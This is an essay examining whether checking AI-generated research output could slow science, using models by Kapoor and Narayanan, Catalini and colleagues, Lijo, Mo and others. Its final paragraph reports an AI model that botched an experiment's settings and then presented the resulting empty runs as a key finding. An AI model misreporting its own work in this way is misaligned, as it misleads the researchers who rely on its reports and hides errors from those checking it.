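# Could the work of checking AI output slow research? The argument set against fast take-off and plateau forecasts

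## Three forecasts: take-off, plateau and a slowdown caused by checking

Scientific research consists of producing results and checking whether they are correct. This checking, or verification, includes reading a proof line by line, recalculating a table, rerunning code, repeating an experiment and reviewing a colleague's manuscript before a journal publishes it. Generative AI, software that writes text and computer code on request, has made it much easier to produce results. It has not obviously made them easier to verify, and scientific progress depends on both, as Achim (2026) observes in *The Verification Bottleneck*, an economic study of peer review. Research could therefore slow down even as AI keeps improving, because scientists would face more output than they can check. This forecast competes with two more familiar ones, a fast take-off and a plateau.

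A fast take-off is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability, driven by AI that does AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes one version, in which AI systems that can do the whole job of developing AI build better systems, which build better ones in turn. If their research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, AI could become dramatically more capable within months, even without more computer chips.

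A plateau is a lasting halt, or near-halt, in the growth of AI capability. It is one of four scenarios in an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). In this scenario, called "Progress Stalls", the most advanced systems stay at roughly the same level while companies keep finding uses for them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data are compatible with a plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to measurements of how long a task AI models can complete half the time, and found that the steepest stretch had passed in June 2025. They offered the curve as a rival hypothesis, not a rigorous forecast. The next model released departed from it, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI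 Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software task leading models finish half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Several writers forecast a slowdown, including some who are enthusiastic about AI. The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in May 2024 that using language models to turn out a hundred times more low-value papers "will not accelerate science, it will slow it down", a comment reposted by Willison (2024). *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies in which researchers worked with Google's AI models, predicts that the bottleneck of science will shift entirely from generating ideas to verifying them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) treats the shift as having already happened. Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan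 (2025), make the broadest case in *Could AI slow science?*, although much of their argument is about things other than checking.

The take-off and plateau forecasts concern what AI can do, while the slowdown forecast concerns what the research system can absorb, so research could slow even as AI keeps improving. Official scenario exercises largely overlook this possibility. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish their scenarios only by the pace of AI progress, and they treat a heavy need for human review as a symptom of weak AI. In their scenarios, people review a great deal if progress stalls and mostly set general directions if it continues. In the slowdown forecast, more capable AI increases the need for review because it produces more to check. The Government Office for Science considers five uncertainties besides capability, including adoption and jobs, but not the capacity to check research,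 and it lists faster scientific breakthroughs as a possible benefit.

The forecasts are still connected, because AI that improves enough might take over the checking and remove the bottleneck it had created. A plateau would not necessarily ease the bottleneck, since researchers could go on adopting existing tools for years and adding to the output waiting to be checked.

### Output, progress and three separate claims

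Research output is what researchers produce, such as papers, proofs, code and hypotheses, whether or not it is right or useful. Research progress is growth in reliable and useful knowledge. Output is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of progress, which has no agreed unit. Writers on AI and science often confuse the two, and they also fail to distinguish three claims of very different strength.

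| Claim | What it asserts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More checking | The verification burden grows: checking takes up more hours of scarce expert time | Records of working time, review loads |
| Limited gain | Research speeds up with AI, but by less than it would if checking were free | Output that rises faster than established results, with work queuing to be checked |
| Net slowdown | Research progress is slower than it would have been without AI | A comparison with similar research that did without AI |

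Suppose a laboratory establishes ten sound results a year without AI. It adopts AI, drafts a hundred candidate results and doubles the hours it spends on checking. If it ends the year with twenty sound results, but would have had forty if checking took no time, checking has limited the gain from AI without eliminating it. AI has slowed the laboratory down only if it ends the year with fewer than ten. Checking hours double in both cases, so that increase alone can't show whether AI has slowed research.

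Anyone who forecasts a net slowdown, rather than a limited gain, must also explain why it would last, since a laboratory that found itself worse off could stop using the tool. The slowdown would persist only if people misjudged the tool, felt obliged to use it because their rivals did, or shifted the extra work onto others, as when an author writes a manuscript quickly with AI and a reviewer spends hours checking it.

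Many familiar reasons for doubting that AI will transform science support only a forecast of limited gains. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists failed experiments, waiting times for reagents and shared equipment, ethics approval for human and animal studies, legal agreements over data, the years needed to train a scientist, and peer review. Most of these are not forms of checking, though all of them would hold research back however good AI became. Because they existed before AI, they limit how much AI can speed research up, but they don't make research slower than it was.

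### The production-progress paradox

An essay published on 16 July 2025 opens with AI company leaders' predictions of cures for cancer, a doubled human lifespan and a century of progress in a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote it, think the common-sense assumption behind such predictions, that faster scientists mean faster science, is unsafe. The Catholic Church welcomed the printing press as a way to print Bibles and strengthen its authority, but did not foresee all its effects. A technology that helps each scientist could likewise affect science as a whole in unexpected ways.

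Kapoor and Narayanan start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The yearly number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. The number of people who write them has grown even faster, and the seven countries that spend the most on research and development quadrupled their investment between 2000 and 2021. But progress, by any available measure, has stayed constant or slowed. They use "progress" to mean breakthroughs in understanding, such as plate tectonics. Before geologists accepted that continents move, they explained mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of further papers within that theory would have explained what plate tectonics does.

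Since nobody can measure progress directly, the essay assembles five indirect measures.

The economic argument comes from Bloom and colleagues. If economic growth ultimately comes from new ideas, and growth holds steady or declines while the number of researchers rises exponentially, then each researcher must be contributing less. They also found this fall in research productivity in particular industries, measuring progress by Moore's law in semiconductors, crop yields in agriculture and life expectancy in medicine.

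Two measures use Nobel Prizes. Matt Clancy, who writes on the economics of innovation, calculated the share of each year's prize-winning discoveries that had appeared in the preceding twenty years. That share fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, so either great discoveries have become rarer or the world takes longer to recognise them. Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, even though research funding and staff had grown enormously.

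The remaining two measures come from the papers themselves. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in paper titles, as a rough measure of the range of topics science covers, and found that the count stopped growing in the early 2000s. Park and colleagues scored papers and patents for disruptiveness. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Disruptive papers make up a shrinking share of all papers, though their number has stayed roughly constant. Disruptiveness is the most contested of the five measures. Citation habits change over time, the decline comes from a plotting error according to one critique, and AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, does not score as disruptive.

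Together, the measures are good evidence that science gets less progress out of each researcher and each dollar than it used to, but much weaker evidence that progress itself has slowed. If a growing workforce makes a constant number of breakthroughs, productivity falls while the rate of progress stays the same. The authors concede that the aggregate picture is less clear.

One explanation for the fall in productivity is that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Kapoor and Narayanan think this may be partly true within individual fields but doubt that it explains the overall fall, because new tools keep opening new fields, and because people have declared sciences finished shortly before a revolution, as they did with physics in the 1890s. They lean towards the explanation that science produces too many papers. Chu and Evans found that when a field publishes a very large number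 of papers each year, scholars focus on those that everyone already cites, and new work has difficulty entering the canon. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives other possible explanations: newcomers must learn more before they can contribute, disciplines have fragmented, and research teams have become larger, slower and more cautious.

### Why AI might widen the gap, and how much of that is checking

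If overproduction is the problem, a machine for producing more is a poor remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the hold-up. The comparison is apt, but it supports less than their essay's title suggests. Extra lanes lengthen the queue, but the booth still lets through as many cars per hour as before. Similarly, progress can speed up while the gap between output and progress widens, if output speeds up more. For science to slow down, the booth would have to work more slowly.

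Two of the essay's reasons bear on that, and both involve checking. The first is that attention is scarce. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so each additional weak paper makes it harder for a strong but unfamiliar one to find readers. Strictly speaking, this is a problem of screening, which means using quick, visible signs to decide which work deserves close examination, but screening and verification take up the same experts' time.

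The other is error. According to the essay, scientists are poor software engineers, and reviewers seldom look at the code behind a paper even when it contains most of the science. Often the code is unavailable. Of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data and code, 93% came with neither on request. A 2016 study found spreadsheet errors in a fifth of genetics papers, some of them because Excel had turned gene names into dates. AI brings more researchers into work that amounts to software development, and using an AI tool takes much less competence than spotting its mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more such errors, based on their collection of flawed machine-learning papers from 30 fields. Undetected errors can slow research overall, because scientists waste time building on false results. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025),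 submitted to two US senators a fortnight before the essay, also says that peer reviewers often lack the knowledge to judge AI methods and that the volume of papers had strained review systems "to the breaking point".

The rest of the case would stand even if checking were perfect and free:

- **Careers.** Universities reward publication counts, which favours safe projects over risky ones. The submission to the senators cites a 2024 study in which researchers who adopted AI published 67% more papers and became team leaders four years earlier, so individuals have every reason to adopt it whatever it does for their field.
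- **Choice of topic.** Hao and colleagues, who studied six fields, found that papers using AI tend to solve known problems within existing frameworks rather than raise new ones.
- **Flawed theories.** Astronomers kept an Earth-centred model of the heavens accurate for centuries by adding small corrective circles to the orbits. AI that predicts well from a wrong theory could prolong the theory's life in the same way. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on ten million planetary orbits; it predicted orbits very well and had not worked out the law of gravity.
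- **Lost understanding.** The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field, and most of what they had understood about it went with them. AI that solves open problems wholesale might empty other fields in the same manner.

The worry about understanding is also, indirectly, a worry about checking. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, count the ability to challenge and reject a claim as part of understanding, and consider it among the parts that heavy reliance on AI erodes most readily. A community that stops understanding its results would eventually lose the people who can check them. But Heidari and Mohseni also distinguish understanding from knowledge, and allow that science might accumulate correct, usable findings that nobody can explain.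 Those who hold that science progresses by understanding would call that a failure, but it would be rapid progress if progress means gaining reliable and useful knowledge.

### Which AI, and which slowdown?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that the essay's framing was misleading. In the commenter's view, the leaders whose predictions open the essay are talking about future AI very different from the language models of July 2025, while Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is about AI much like those models. The commenter thought this was a perfectly good subject, but that the argument didn't answer the predictions.

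The objection is fair, and it weakens some of the essay's arguments more than others. The arguments from faulty code and from prediction without explanation depend on weaknesses that better AI might not have, and AI has improved a great deal since the essay came out. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that advances could help, though they add that this would take radical changes in how scientists build their models. The argument from attention is stronger. Scientists don't get more hours to read when AI improves, and a flood of competent papers strains them as much as a flood of bad ones, perhaps more, because competent papers are harder to dismiss at a glance. This argument fails only if AI also does the reading. Heidari and Mohseni avoid the objection by assuming from the outset that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, but they defend human understanding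 and control, not the speed of research.

A more serious difficulty is that all of this evidence comes from before scientists had generative AI. The Nobel figures end in 2015, and the count of title phrases levelled off in the early 2000s. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the subject, includes a 2017 paper by Funk and Owen-Smith that found disruptiveness falling across 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005. Kapoor and Narayanan told the senators that the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and they blamed academic incentives that reward quantity.

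One long expansion of research output failed to bring proportional progress, so the paradox gives reason to suspect that another might fail too. It cannot by itself show what AI does to research. The comparison is loose because the earlier expansion came largely from more people and more money, and the added people could review papers as well as write them. AI adds papers without adding reviewers, so the outcome could be worse than the historical record suggests, or better if AI frees existing reviewers' time.

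The old trend also makes any new effect harder to see, because research productivity could keep falling for reasons unrelated to AI. A test would have to find a break from that trend, and the five measures are badly suited to finding one soon. Prize committees now often reward work more than twenty years old, and the disruptiveness score that Funk and Owen-Smith used counts citations from the five years after publication, so a paper from 2025 will not have a complete score until 2030.

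## When does checking cancel the time that AI saves?

Some simple arithmetic shows how much checking it would take to wipe out the time that AI saves. It starts from Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. Blekhman rests the case for slow progress on the same rule. Suppose a tool speeds up a share s of the work k times and leaves the rest alone. If the job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − s and the faster part takes s/k, so:

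speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time generating candidate designs, and AI does that twenty times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.235 times as fast. If generation were instant, the job would go 1.25 times as fast.

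Estimates of k vary widely. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated that the AI of the time gave a speed-up of about 2 times. They thought future systems might reach 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones, though the eight senior researchers they consulted doubted that experiments would speed up so much. Among the cases they collected, a robotic system made a set of 20 compounds 1.7 times as fast as chemists working by hand, and an AI agent took five minutes to do a gene-expression analysis that two specialist facilities quoted at 10 to 12 hours. For a tool that covers 60% of the work, a k of 2 gives an overall speed-up of 1.43, a k of 10 gives 2.17 and a k of 100 gives 2.46, close to the limit of 2.5.

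The formula never gives a result below 1 as long as the tool is faster than a person, so slow steps that AI leaves alone can't cause a net slowdown.

The ceiling is only a rough guide, because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, one after another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can change the mix within a fixed budget. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that take up a third of the budget, Amdahl's ceiling would be a 1.5-fold speedup, but Jones gets 2.25-fold. The laboratory moves its money to the remaining tasks and, up to a point, substitutes AI work for human work. A chemist with unlimited simulations might manage with fewer experiments. Even so, Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks that people now do before progress could go ten times as fast, however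 good it was at those tasks.

The timing of the work matters too. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that people can check one batch of results while AI prepares the next, which shortens a project even if the total hours stay the same. But a draft that AI finishes a month early saves no time if it waits for the same review slot.

### Adding the hours of checking

AI's output needs checking and repair that the old way of working did not. If these take c units of time, the job now takes (1 − s) + s/k + c. This is slower than before if c is greater than s(1 − 1/k), the time AI saves. For example, if AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, checking and repair cancel the saving when they take 54% of the original time. As AI gets faster, the saving approaches s, the time people used to spend on that part of the work, so if checking and repair take longer than doing that part by hand, no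 increase in AI's speed will save time overall.

Repairing AI output can easily take more effort than inspecting it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in AI-assisted work into specifying what is wanted, inspecting the result, repairing errors and breaking the job into pieces. In one simulation, 80% of the decisions in a job are new to the AI, which gets only 30% of those right. The human effort comes to 1.99 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a single decision. Inspection accounts for 0.05 units and repair for about 1.14. In another simulation, a stronger AI catches four-fifths of its own errors and meets fewer new decisions, and the total drops to 0.36. Liang chose these inputs for illustration, so the simulations don't show how often real research resembles either case.

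Liang also argues that better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but that a job twice as large still takes twice the total human effort. The reduction can be large. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only 37% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, someone must check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, they must check it only every 223 steps. Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the job where software tests or formal proofs can do the checking.

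Jones's model can't produce a net slowdown, whatever its inputs, because it assigns a task to a machine only if the machine costs less than a person. The model therefore leaves out cases where people misjudge the savings or shift work onto reviewers.

### A worked example

Suppose a paper takes its authors 100 hours, and other people spend 24 hours reviewing it. AI then does 60 hours of the authors' work ten times faster, but the authors spend 10 hours checking and repairing its output. The authors and reviewers belong to one group of researchers, who have 1,600 hours to divide between writing and reviewing. These numbers are illustrative.

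| Hours per paper | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do | 60 | 6 |
| The authors' other work | 40 | 40 |
| Checking and repairing AI's output | 0 | 10 |
| Review by others | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | **124** | **80** |
| Papers from 1,600 hours | 12.9 | 20 |

The group produces 55% more papers. If the authors could trust the AI's work without checking it, they would produce 22.9 papers instead of 20, so checking reduces the gain but leaves most of it. A faster AI would help little. Making it ten times faster again would save 5.4 hours per paper, barely more than halving the checking time would.

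Suppose half of the papers were sound before AI, which makes about 6.5 sound papers. With AI, the group produces fewer sound papers than before only if less than about 32% of its 20 papers are sound. Because each paper takes 35% fewer hours, the sound share has to fall by more than 35% of its old value, whatever that was, before progress falls. If AI only doubled the speed of the work it took over, progress would fall once the sound share dropped from one half to below 42%.

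This calculation counts an unsound paper as worth nothing, which is generous, since other researchers may waste time building on it. If each unsound paper did enough harm to cancel a fifth of the value of a sound one, the break-even share would rise from 32% to 38%.

Longer reviews could also cancel the gain. If quality stayed the same, reviewers would have to spend 68 hours on each paper instead of 24. Authors might add to reviewing time by skipping their own 10 hours of checking and leaving it to the reviewers. They would benefit, because their own time would fall to 46 hours, but research as a whole would be slower only if reviewing then took more than 78 hours. A smaller increase in reviewing time, to 43 hours per paper, would cancel the gain if the share of sound papers also fell from 50% to 40%.

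Reviewing can also take time away from research. In the example, the group spends 480 hours on reviewing instead of 310 because it has more papers to review, and the totals already include this. But people outside the group who do no reviewing might also start submitting papers written with AI. Each of these papers would take the group 24 hours to review. About 24 of them would bring the group's own output back down to 12.9 papers, and if none of the 24 were sound, any further submissions would make research slower than it was before AI.

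If reviewers instead refused extra work and kept to their original 310 hours, they would still review 12.9 papers, while authors could use the rest of the group's time to write 23, leaving about ten waiting for review. The group would write 78% more papers but review no more than before, so AI would neither speed up research nor slow it down. Research would slow down only if the reviewed papers were worse than before, which can happen when editors find it harder to pick out the good ones, as in Achim's model of peer review.

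In this example, a fall in quality is the most likely cause of a net slowdown, because a drop of about a third would be enough, whereas reviewing time would have to almost triple to cause one.

### When doing gets cheaper and checking does not

The example fixes the cost of checking in advance. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how that cost might change as AI improves. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) They give every task two costs:

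cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience

The first cost falls as companies add computers and data. No part of the second, the cost of checking, falls with computing power. Errors can take anywhere from milliseconds to show, when a computer rejects faulty code, to years, when an investor backs a new company. This wait adds to the cost because somebody has to answer for the result in the meantime. Experienced people can often foresee the result, which shortens the wait, but they charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

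AI takes over a task when automating it costs less than paying a person. People can afford to check the result when checking costs less than a budget that depends on what the task is worth. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The table uses invented numbers for 100 kinds of task.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it more cheaply than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 | Runaway Risk Zone: 40 |
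| **AI does not** | Human Artisan Zone: 10 | Pure Tacit Zone: 10 |

Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what AI can do cheaply and what people can afford to check the "Measurability Gap". In this example, AI can do 80 kinds of task cheaply and people can afford to check 50, so the gap is 30. That understates the problem, because the 50 include 10 kinds that AI can't do cheaply. People can afford to check only 40 of the 80 kinds that AI can do, which leaves 40 that they can't.

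Only AI work in the Safe Industrial Zone adds to the economy's productive capacity. Catalini and colleagues expect AI's abilities to grow faster than people's ability to verify its work, so that verification increasingly limits AI's value. This limit reduces the gain from AI, but it can't by itself leave the economy worse off than it was without AI, because verified AI work still adds to what people do.

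Two other parts of the model could slow research. First, companies have an incentive to use AI's work even when nobody can afford to check it. This unverified work uses up real resources and may produce things that merely look useful. Second, the supply of experts shrinks, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, which AI takes over first. In the model, expertise grows through a combination of schooling and practice and decays at a steady rate. Without practice, it declines however much schooling people receive, unless they practise on simulated cases.

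The model's central result depends partly on a definition. Once a computer can carry out a check, such as running a standard test on a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues count the check as part of doing the work, not as verification. Verification in their sense is therefore only the checking that computers can't yet do, so it isn't surprising that more computing power doesn't make it cheaper. How much of the checking in science falls into that category is an empirical question, and the answer will change as AI improves.

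### Research as a chain of stages

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, look more closely at where checking comes in the research process. They describe research as a chain of four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something to test and testing it. Their main example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The productivity of research is the product of four numbers:

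productivity = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team finds a question in a given period, and β measures how easily it forms an idea from existing knowledge. γ is the chance that a candidate design passes its test, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. Because the four are multiplied, a very low value at any stage slows the whole process.

But multiplication also means that an improvement at one stage raises productivity by the same factor. If AI makes γ ten times higher, productivity rises tenfold even though the tests are no faster. Amdahl's law, in which the slow part of a job limits the benefit of speeding up the rest, doesn't limit this gain because better designs reduce the amount of testing. If one candidate molecule in 1,000 binds to the protein, a team can expect to run about 1,000 tests before it succeeds. If AI raises the rate to one in 100,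 the team can expect to run about 100. In the worked example, the equivalent would be AI that raised the share of sound papers instead of lowering it.

AI can therefore reduce the work of checking or add to it, depending largely on whether researchers use it to choose fewer, better candidates or to produce more of them. The equation doesn't cover shortages of people to run the tests, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team is always large enough, but they expect shortages in practice. They suggest that in materials science, AI draws researchers towards designing new materials, while making them in the laboratory remains an understaffed step that limits the pace of research.

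### Will checking fall 30,000-fold behind?

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, forecasts a far larger mismatch than any in these models. Mo projects that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The projection is based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months, and every four months in 2024 and 2025. Over five years, the slower pace gives eight doublings (Mo rounds down from 8.6), or a factor of 256, and the faster pace gives 15, or a factor of 32,768. Mo assumes that human checking capacity stays constant.

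The larger problem is that the projection measures the length of the tasks that AI can do, not the amount of research it produces. By the UK Government Office for Science's figures, the length of software tasks that AI can do grew 180-fold in under two years, faster than even Mo's faster case, but the number of papers scientists published grew by far less. Results from longer tasks may well be harder to check, but there is no reason to expect the difficulty to rise in proportion to the length.

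The assumption that checking capacity stays constant is also doubtful, but correcting for growth in the number of checkers changes the result little. If capacity grew by 10% a year, it would be 61% higher after five years, and Mo's range would still run from about 160 to about 20,000. Hiring could not plausibly keep up with exponential growth on that scale.

Having machines do a larger share of the checking would make a difference. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the share of output that gets checked is m + (1 − m) × h, where m is the share of checking that machines can handle and h is the fraction of the rest that human capacity covers. With m at 20% and enough people for half of the remaining work, 60% gets checked. Now suppose that people do all the checking today and can just keep up, and that output grows 256-fold, the lower end of Mo's range. Only slightly more than 20% of output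 would get checked if m were 20%, and slightly more than 90% if m were 90%. To check everything without extra human time, machines would have to do 99.6% of the checking.

Mo anticipates this reply and answers that AI checkers would themselves need checking, so the chain must end in human judgement. Even if that is right, human capacity need not be constant, because people can review more if machines first remove the obvious failures. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system to do this. Mo also proposes sorting results into three levels, with automatic checks for some, human inspection of random samples and flagged items for others, and full review for the most important claims. If this worked, each reviewer could cover more research. The projection is best read as a warning about what might happen if science changed nothing, and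 Mo's own proposals are meant to prevent that.

Mo does not measure checking capacity, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, to validate and interpret its predictions. Checking capacity can therefore grow with demand, at least in well-funded fields, though this hiring may have left fewer biologists for other work. The Missing Junior Loop suggests instead that science could have fewer capable checkers in ten years than it has now.

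An organisation could miss such a decline if it counted only the errors its staff caught with the help of software. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes testing the same people with and without an automated checker. In its worked example, the software contributes 6.25 to a combined error-detection score of about 9, and the people's own skill contributes about 2.5. Repeating the test over several years would show whether that skill was improving or declining.

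## Checking AI output in one's own work

The break-even calculation depends on how long people spend checking and fixing AI output. A researcher who gets code, a literature summary or a data analysis from an AI model can read it, run the code or recalculate the numbers, and trace claims to their sources. If something is wrong, the researcher has to fix it or start again.

Most researchers seem to take only some of these steps. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from the summer of 2025, in which researchers each described one programming task done with AI and how they had judged the result. Of these, 52.8% described running the code. Others looked at its output, read the code or inspected a graph it had drawn. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person. Some researchers may have made checks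 they didn't mention, but the low figures are consistent with how informally scientists tested their software long before AI.

Code that runs without crashing can still be wrong. A script that accidentally drops a tenth of the patients from a data set will still draw a plausible graph. Scientists have trouble noticing such errors because they often write code to explore data or simulate something they can't observe directly, so they don't know what the correct output looks like. Their confidence is also a poor guide. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between the checks people described and their confidence in their own judgement of the output. Confidence was instead correlated with trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task alone.

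Tracing the sources of AI output is slow when the tool doesn't show them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), users of an AI system for literature reviews asked for clearer links between its output and its source papers, and 69.8% wanted more points where they could intervene manually.

The choice between repairing a result and starting again can decide whether AI saves any time worth having. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, works this out for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI draft. GPT-5, a model from 2025, wrote a draft in under five minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert threw away all the other drafts and did those tasks by hand, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without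 AI. If the expert could fix every bad draft instantly, it would go 3.56 times as fast. Even a perfect model that answered at once could not beat 3.7 times while the review still took 109 minutes. (That figure is the time GDPval's graders took, so it only approximates a real review.)

### Why rare errors can cost more to find

People can quickly reject code that crashes, but a fluent report with one wrong number takes longer to check because they have to read all of it to find the error. They have to read a flawless report just as carefully to learn that it has no errors. As errors become rarer, people read more correct material for each one they find.

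Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error that gets through costs c minutes to deal with later, and one that the checker catches costs R minutes to repair. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the checking time that minimises the total cost is:

V = κ × ln(q × (c − R) / κ)

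In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft and will find one error for every two and a quarter hours of checking. If only 1% do, the checker should spend less than a minute on each. Checking then takes less time overall, but the checker finds one error for every nine hours of checking, which is four times as long.

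The total can also rise if the remaining errors are harder to spot. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical tools, with the same costs for repairs and missed errors.

| | Frequent, obvious errors | Rarer, well-hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that contain an error | 30% | 10% |
| Average time to find an error | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| Best checking time per draft | 5 minutes | 22 minutes |
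| Drafts that still contain an error afterwards | 0.2% | 3.4% |

The second tool makes a third as many errors as the first, but its output takes four times as long to check, and about twenty times as many errors remain in the finished work.

In the model, a sensible checker spends less time on each draft as AI improves, which offsets the drop in AI errors. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, that happens when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% sure that a tool had reached that level, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. These exact results depend on the assumed search formula, and Lijo found that some of them fail under other formulas.

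A more robust result is that people who trust AI too much work faster and make more mistakes. In the example, someone who thinks a tool is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a draft on checking but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come back. A study that timed only the checking would show a saving. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, which let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that 3% of drafts contained an error, and in none when told the true rate of 30%.

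Something similar happened in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix later. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have had little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

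### How reliable is AI now?

GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models make far fewer obvious mistakes. Their abilities are still uneven, but Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. Checkers presumably also find it harder to know where to look.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures the errors that AI models still make on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. But on average they answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each for only 85.8% of groups. The error rates are higher than in ordinary use because the test includes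 only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

The pattern of the errors matters more for checking than the rate, because it undermines several cheap ways of catching them:

- **Asking again.** In four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, was right every time on 97.5% of questions and at least once on 97.9%. It was therefore wrong all four times on 2.1% and inconsistent on only 0.4%. A researcher who asks twice and gets the same answer learns little. Repetition exposes more errors in weaker models, which vary more from one try to the next.
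- **Testing a similar case.** In most of the groups where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right every time. A correct answer to one question says little about the next.
- **Looking for implausible answers.** In about 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.
- **Watching for expressions of doubt.** Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, so most wrong answers came without a warning.

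Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which should concern anyone who uses AI to read charts or photographs. People are well suited to catching these errors. Kelly and colleagues found that people did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and arithmetic, where the models made few mistakes. Overall, people were not more accurate than the models. Individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right.

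Research tasks are longer and vaguer than these. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard it sets for its employees. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard.

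A score of 65% does not mean that AI does 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to evaluate the output and fix each mistake. Some of those mistakes are hard to see. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to check the experiment's settings to discover the error.

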